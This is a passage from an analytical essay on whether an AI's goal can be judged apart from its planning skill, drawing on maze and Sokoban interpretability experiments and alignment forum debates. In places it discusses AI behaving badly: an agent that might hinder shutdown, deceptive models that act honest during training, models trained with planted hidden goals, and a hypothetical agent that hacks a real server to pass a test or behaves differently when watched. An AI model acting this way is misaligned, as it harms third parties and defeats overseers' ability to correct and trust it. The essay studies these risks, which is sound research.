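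Mini and colleagues could predict whether the network would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps between them. A good planner would generally use only the number of steps. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which it pursues. But we could also attribute the difference to P, for instance if the network's goal is always to reach the cheese but it often fails to detect cheese that is far away.

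The network stores its intermediate results in grids called channels, whose positions roughly match positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

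A second measurement gave weaker evidence. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and by 0.88% when they matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

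They then edited the channels by hand. In one channel, they set one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network to a large positive number. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. On a single ten-step path, a mean of 0.647 gives only a 1.3% chance of following the path exactly. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

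This tiny edit can direct the network to many destinations without retraining, and the network still finds its way through the maze. But the edit may change a belief rather than a goal. If the network's goal is to reach cheese, a high value in the wrong place may mislead it about where the cheese is. We could mislead a person in the same way by telling them that the restaurant had moved, without changing what they wanted for dinner.

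Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector encoded how much the network values cheese, its effect shouldn't depend so heavily on where the cheese is. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, although it might be expected to strengthen a desire for cheese.

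They made a similar vector for the top-right corner, using a version of the maze with a path that reached higher up. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the network any less likely to go there. The corner vector is perhaps a better candidate for a change of goal, since it can change which of two destinations the network heads for, but it may only make the network represent an open path to the corner. These experiments also don't show that the network compares candidate routes by an explicit criterion, so being able to steer it doesn't mean we have found a mesa-objective.

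### Changing plans in Sokoban

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in networks that play Sokoban. The player has to push every box onto a target square and can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game without being given a model of how it works. They trained probes on the network's internal state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had more time to compute.

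To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited its internal state to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use and the first move of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with edits of similar size in random directions for comparison.

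| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random edits varied widely between sets of random directions, but the planned edits clearly did better. After the edit, the agent kept its skill, since it still solved the puzzle. It also kept its goal, since it was still trying to get the boxes onto the targets, though by a worse route. P produces a plan when it pursues M, so replacing the plan bypasses both P and M without separating them.

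In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on standard difficult levels. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when an edit only had to work for at least one of the three alternative directions without getting the box stuck. They also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, which is closer to a goal than a direction is. Editing that prediction worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the more generous count.

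When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually made a better one and followed that. This could mean that something more lasting than the plan, such as a goal, guides the network's planning. They suggest a less interesting explanation, that they had edited only one square, so the rest of the network still held information that contradicted the edit. They also looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. If they're right, it has no mesa-objective in the 2019 sense.

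*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* analyzes the same network in more detail and reaches a different conclusion, that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It identifies 59 channels that directly store the planned moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't store plans. Other parts of the network extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* bases its conclusion on a comparison of these activations to a value function, an estimate of how good each move is.

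However, the learned values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step and so favors short solutions, but the activations don't reflect the length of a plan. The network still tends to choose short paths, because it extends each path only a few squares at a time and a shorter path usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers confirmed this by using the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

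This makes a clean swap hard even to define. Part of what B rewards, finishing quickly, is built into the search procedure. If we define M as whatever the activations encode, M leaves out the preference for finishing quickly, and P supplies it. Improving P so that it found every path at once might then remove the preference for short paths, although M hadn't changed. If we instead count the preference as part of M, then M includes the speed at which the search spreads, and we can't replace M without altering the search.

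The researchers changed the optimizer while apparently leaving the goal alone. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards maintain longer plans and solve a 40-by-40 level. The swapped-goal comparison would require the opposite kind of edit, one that made the network push boxes onto some other kind of square while planning just as well as before.

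### Language models

A prompt can change what a language model does without changing any of its parameters, one of the cases raised in the forum discussion. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values and then gave the answer. Gopher also correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

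Shah and colleagues describe the goal that Gopher picked up as asking at least one question before giving the answer. A different prompt would presumably have produced a different goal without any change to the parameters. But a prompt also provides information. If we added an example with no unknowns and the odd questions stopped, we might have corrected Gopher's goal or a mistaken idea of what counts as an unknown. P can change while the parameters stay fixed, because P includes beliefs and the model forms some of those from the prompt.

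One way to study hidden goals in such models is to plant one. Developers train a model on a secret objective, and auditors try to discover it. The developers can then check the auditors' answer against that objective. But CoinRun shows that a network trained on one objective may learn to pursue another, so correctly identifying the training objective doesn't establish what M is.

It also doesn't show that the goal is separate from the skills that serve it. Suppose auditors correctly report that developers trained a model to steer customers towards one company's products. The auditors may have worked this out from the model's answers or its training data, without locating a goal inside it. To run a clean swap, they would have to make a small edit that made the model promote a different company's products, then check that it was still as persuasive and well informed. If it became less persuasive,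 the edit might have damaged P, or the model might have had sales techniques that worked only for the first company's products.

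## When should the goal be judged, and when the whole system?

When developers release a model, improve it or investigate its failures, they need to know whether to worry about the mesa-objective M or the combined system (P, M). They have to make these decisions even though nobody can yet reliably find a goal inside an AI system. Alignment researchers have mostly treated the question as a dispute over what "alignment" should mean.

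### Intentions and outcomes

The forum discussion *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* distinguishes *intent alignment*, in which an AI's intentions match what is good, from *outcome alignment*, in which its effects match what is good. We judge something like M for intent alignment, and (P, M) in a particular environment for outcome alignment.

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He compares the AI to a human assistant who goes out to buy apples because she thinks the operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, and learning about the oranges would make her better at her job but not more aligned.

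This verdict depends on how we describe her goal. If her goal is to do whatever the operator wants, her mistake about apples is a fault in P, but if it is to buy apples, the fault is in M. Christiano chose the first reading, though he thought the second was also defensible. He admitted that "trying" is imprecise when applied to an AI, and that the question may make no sense for a system too weak to recognize its operator.

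In the outcome sense, an AI that wants to kill everyone but behaves well because it couldn't get away with it would count as aligned. One participant in a later argument about terminology found this odd. Another answered that plenty of political alliances are like that, and that calling a person or country "aligned" mostly means predicting how they will act.

### The case for judging the whole system

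A goal causes harm only when an optimizer acts on it, and even an optimizer with a good goal can do a great deal of harm. For example, Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned AI might make includes building an unaligned AI by accident.

Wei Dai worried about less obvious mistakes. An AI that sincerely wants to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment can't keep up. It might also respond to requests for advice with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai objected that separating motivation from competence puts these problems under competence, where people will assume they matter less.

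Rohin Shah defended the separation. He expected a well-motivated AI to realize easily that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Such an AI could still make mistakes, but he thought they were much less likely to cause human extinction. Dai asked how the AI would know which actions were irreversible. No action can be undone in every detail, so an action counts as reversible only if whatever we can't undo is unimportant. The AI needs some understanding of people's values to judge that.

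Dai is right about this, but caution probably takes less knowledge of values than bold action does. A cleaning robot doesn't have to fully understand its owner's tastes to ask before throwing away a box of old letters. It does have to use P to recognize that the letters might matter. Shah's reply is a good reason to care a lot about M, but it still relies on a fairly competent optimizer.

The division between goal and optimizer may also be artificial. In the approach Shah favors, failures in new situations lie on a spectrum from losing skills to skillfully doing something nobody wanted, with no clear line between them. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level seem to belong at the skillful end, but we could also say they never learned the skill of finding coins.

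Commenters on Mikulik's note about two-dimensional robustness struggled to agree on even one example of a pure capability failure. One suggested an image classifier that mislabels pandas, since a classifier has no mesa-objective. Another asked why that wasn't a failure to have the objective "classify pandas accurately". A third offered a better example, a robot that searches for plans that score well on a hand-written reward. In new surroundings it scores badly because good plans are too hard for its search to find. We could infer some other reward from the robot's behavior and call that its real goal, but the commenter thought this was going too far.

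The robot example is a good reply to the worry that dividing the goal from the optimizer is artificial. The robot's engineers wrote the reward and the search procedure separately, so the division reflects how they built it. The Sokoban studies showed that it is still an open question whether a trained network has a similar division.

Judging the whole system also requires dividing it from its environment. The forum user jbkjr, in *All of jbkjr's Comments + Replies*, doubted that anyone could draw this boundary except as a useful fiction. Edouard Harris replied that without a boundary we couldn't answer the question "the mesa-objective of what?" The same question arises about (P, M). If a language model can run programs and read notes from earlier sessions, a developer judging the whole system has to decide whether the programs and notes are part of it.

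### The case for judging the goal

If a compensating error is all that keeps a bad goal from doing damage, a test of the whole system will give a good result until the system learns to correct that error. Ordinary tests also don't show what kind of failure has occurred. As Mikulik notes, the usual measure of robustness compares a system's score on the base objective in familiar situations with its score in unfamiliar ones. Two delivery robots that both score 10 in the warehouse where they trained and 0 in a new one are equally fragile by this measure, even if one drives in circles there while the other efficiently delivers every package to the wrong place.

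Mikulik thinks failures of alignment are generally more dangerous than failures of capability, because a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down. One commenter added that failures of capability might go away as models get larger, while failures of alignment get worse. If so, two robots with the same score today would need quite different research if one fails in capability and the other in alignment.

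In a comment on Mikulik's note, William_S suggested a way to measure the capability axis without relying on B:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation.
2. Train a new system until it does equally well on that reward.
3. Count the training steps this took. More steps mean that the original system was more capable.

The procedure handles some awkward cases well. A robot that is stuck behind a wall, and seems to have the goal of being there, correctly gets a low score because a new system would learn to stay there almost at once. The procedure has more trouble with a robot that wanders aimlessly along a complicated path. If the inferred reward is for following exactly that path, a new system might need a long time to match it, and the robot would seem highly capable. The count also depends on the learning algorithm in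 the second step, so another optimizer now affects the result.

Two axes may be too few, because P contains many skills and beliefs, and some can fail while others keep working. A self-driving truck that loses all its skills on an unfamiliar road stops or crashes early. One that loses only the ability to recognize pedestrians keeps driving at full speed and can hit people, even though its goal is to deliver the cargo safely. Not all errors of competence shrink as systems improve, either. Dai's example of wrong but persuasive moral arguments could get worse if a system's ability to persuade grows faster than its moral understanding.

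This is a strong reply to the claim that incompetence is relatively safe, but the two kinds of fault still differ in an important way. If an agent assigns correct probabilities given its evidence, free information can't lower its expected score on its own goal, since it could always ignore the information (again leaving aside how other agents react). Better information therefore helps by the standard of B if the agent's goal is B, but it may not if the agent has another goal. In the sealed-box example, the agent did equally well on B with either goal until it could see inside. Seeing inside then helped if it was pursuing B and hurt if it was pursuing M. Two systems that look the same now may therefore need opposite treatment, because the same improvement makes one better and the other worse.

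### Demski's proposal

Hubinger's 2020 definitions base intent alignment on the behavioural objective. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski proposed basing it on the mesa-objective instead, which he thought was truer to the idea of intent. The behavioural objective comes from what a system does, so a definition based on it is close to a claim about the system's impact, and it becomes unclear why we need a separate notion of intent.

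The change affects what else a system needs in order to behave well.

| | Hubinger | Demski |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The best policy for the behavioural objective would be good for people | The best policy for M would be good for people |
| What else good outcomes require | Capability robustness, or doing well on the behavioural objective in new situations | Inner robustness, or doing well on M in new situations |
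| How to achieve intent alignment | Outer alignment and objective robustness | Outer alignment and inner alignment |

The three-action example shows how the two versions differ. We assume that people want what B rewards, and we infer the behavioural objective by treating the agent as competent.

| Agent | B-score | Intent aligned (Hubinger) | Intent aligned (Demski) | Inner robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
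| Goal B, correct beliefs | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal B, confuses actions 1 and 3 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Goal M, confuses actions 1 and 3 | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Goal M, correct beliefs | 0 | No | No | Yes |

Demski objects that Hubinger's verdicts on intent exactly follow the scores. In Demski's version, the agent with goal M is misaligned all along, and correcting its beliefs only makes it pursue the wrong goal robustly. Inner robustness is desirable in the second row and undesirable in the third. Mikulik remarks that capabilities should be robust only if alignment is too. We can apply that here without guessing the goal from behavior.

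Demski's two conditions, like Hubinger's version, don't quite guarantee good outcomes, though, because a policy can do well on a goal without being optimal for it. Goal H from earlier ranks x highest, as B does, so an agent with this goal is intent aligned. If the agent chooses z, it still scores 8 out of 10 on H, but it scores 0 on B. To rule this out, we would have to require performance close enough to the optimum to exclude z, and how close depends on both goals.

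Another drawback is that the proposal applies only to systems with a mesa-objective. Demski acknowledged that this makes inner robustness a narrower concept than capability robustness. jbkjr agreed that intent should refer to something inside the model, but wanted a notion that also covered messier cases, such as several partly competing heuristics that together determine behavior. People probably don't have an explicit objective function in the brain. If only a mesa-optimizer can have intentions, then people can't act intentionally, and a definition with that result is too narrow.

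Demski was willing to broaden the idea but wasn't sure how. His rough definition was that, with enough time, we could find the places in a network that represent goal content, much as we can find the reward systems in a human brain, and that interfering with them would change the network's apparent objective. jbkjr found this reasonable but doubted that any single part of a network would be a function that everything else optimizes. He also didn't want to define the objective by behavior instead, because a deceptive model would behave just like an honest one during training.

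Demski's own picture of a mind makes it even harder to replace an agent's goal and leave the rest unchanged. He suggested that an agent has no central utility function, but assigns expected values to many events and keeps adjusting them to fit together. If two values conflict, the agent changes the one it holds less firmly. The less easily a value changes, the closer it is to being an ultimate goal rather than a means. If an engineer replaced only a few firmly held values, the agent might gradually adjust them back to fit the rest, so deciding how many to replace would amount to deciding how much of the agent counts as its goal.

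Harris liked inner robustness for another reason. If an agent appears to pursue X in a few experiments and then does badly at X elsewhere, it may never have cared about X, so we learn little about its capability from the result. He first suggested defining M as whatever goal is consistent with the agent's actions in every possible environment. But the theorem he cited, by Amin and Singh, covers only agents that act optimally, so the ambiguity between planner and reward remains. Harris later decided that he had the definitions backwards, and that unlimited experiments would reveal the behavioural objective. A person whose goal is to be happy often does things that make them unhappy, so M need not be consistent with everything an agent does.

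### Objectives or generalization?

These definitions reflect two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. The *objective-focused* approach, which Hubinger and colleagues took in 2019, is to check whether B is a good objective and then whether the model's goal matches it. The *generalization-focused* approach, which Shah prefers, is to check whether training produces good behavior in the situations it covers and then whether the model behaves acceptably everywhere else.

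The two approaches use "outer alignment" differently. In the objective-focused approach, B is outer aligned only if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned. B must therefore give sensible scores even in situations nobody has thought of. In the generalization-focused approach, B only has to encourage good behavior on the training data. This is easier to check, and it ignores the scores B would have given elsewhere, which have no effect on the trained model. However, much more then depends on how the model generalizes.

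The second approach judges the whole system, because a network that does something disastrous out of learned habit has failed just as badly as a mesa-optimizer that does the same. It treats the mesa-objective, if there is one, as evidence of what the system will do.

A definition based on acceptable behavior still has to specify what "acceptable" means. Demski asked Shah how he could do this without a notion of intent, and Shah replied that he didn't hope to. He was happy to define acceptable behavior as "trying to do what we want". But he doubted that real systems have mesa-objectives in the usual sense of the term, such as a simple utility function or the output of a particular neuron. He also thought that we could require acceptable behavior only on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, whereas a mesa-objective has to apply to any input.

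The two sides disagree more about what form intentions take than about whether they matter. Demski pointed out that Shah's plan, which includes looking at why a model does what it does, seems about as difficult as finding a mesa-objective. Limiting the requirement to likely inputs helps only if we know which inputs are likely. jbkjr similarly suggested defining M over a limited set of environments, but Demski doubted that such a set would include the changes that would turn out to matter. He told jbkjr that both approaches looked "a bit doomed" to him.

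The choice between them also affects what a safety argument can establish. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* distinguishes arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely from arguments that an *intentional* catastrophe is very unlikely. If a developer shows that the chance of an intentional catastrophe is at most one in a million, but the chance of an accidental one is one in a thousand, the total risk is still about one in a thousand. Proving things about M is the right priority if the worst catastrophes are intentional, as Hubinger's definitions tend to assume. The generalization-focused approach depends less on that assumption, but its standard is harder to meet because it also covers accidents.

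### Matching the judgment to the decision

**Deploying a fixed system.** If neither the system nor its circumstances will change, its users will experience the effects of (P, M), so the pair should be judged. But even a system with fixed parameters can change by learning from what it reads.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer can release either of two systems in the three-action example. The first pursues M and confuses actions 1 and 3, so it scores 10 on B as long as it stays confused and 0 once it learns the truth. The second pursues N, which prefers y, and always scores 6. If q is the probability that the first system learns the truth before it acts, its expected score is

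10(1 − q)

This is greater than 6 only if q is below 0.4. Now suppose that outcome z is a disaster, with a B-score of −1,000 instead of 0. The expected score becomes

10(1 − q) − 1,000q

and the first system is the better choice only if q is below about 0.4%. Even for a supposedly fixed system, then, a bad goal can outweigh excellent test results if there is a small chance that the error holding it back will disappear.

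When a developer plans to make a system more capable, its current score is a poor guide, because the developer is about to change the optimizer that produced it. It is more useful to ask what better optimizers would do with the mesa-objective M, especially those the upgrade might produce. If nobody knows how far the improvements will go, a perfect optimizer is the natural test. But if the upgrade only lets the system plan a few steps further, that test may reveal problems this system will never have. If the upgrade involves more training, it may also change M, so a favorable judgment of the old goal may not apply to the new system.

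**Diagnosing a failure.** After an accident, the outcome is already known, and the developer needs to know which part to repair. Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network that someone has mistakenly connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into a real business's server. Several causes could have led to the same damage. The agent may have believed that the server was part of the simulation. Its instructions may have been to obtain a file, with no limit on where it could look. Or it may have known that the server was real and off limits, and cared only about passing the test.

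The company could repeat the test in a properly isolated network, this time telling the agent that one server belongs to a real business. If the agent now leaves that server alone, a false belief plausibly explains the original break-in, and clearer information may prevent another. If it breaks in again, the company could add an explicit rule against attacking that server. An agent that stops only after getting the rule may have taken its original instructions too literally.

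If the agent breaks in despite both changes, there is more reason to suspect its goal, but it may not believe what it was told, and it would be right, since the server in the second test is simulated. If it stops, it may have noticed that someone is watching. None of these results would show that the agent has a mesa-objective, because a network that runs on learned habits could respond in the same ways. The company can still fix the network configuration immediately, since that would have prevented the damage under all three explanations. But it needs a diagnosis before it gives the agent better tools, because an agent that broke in by mistake might use them to check what it is attacking, while one that cared only about passing might use them to break into more servers.
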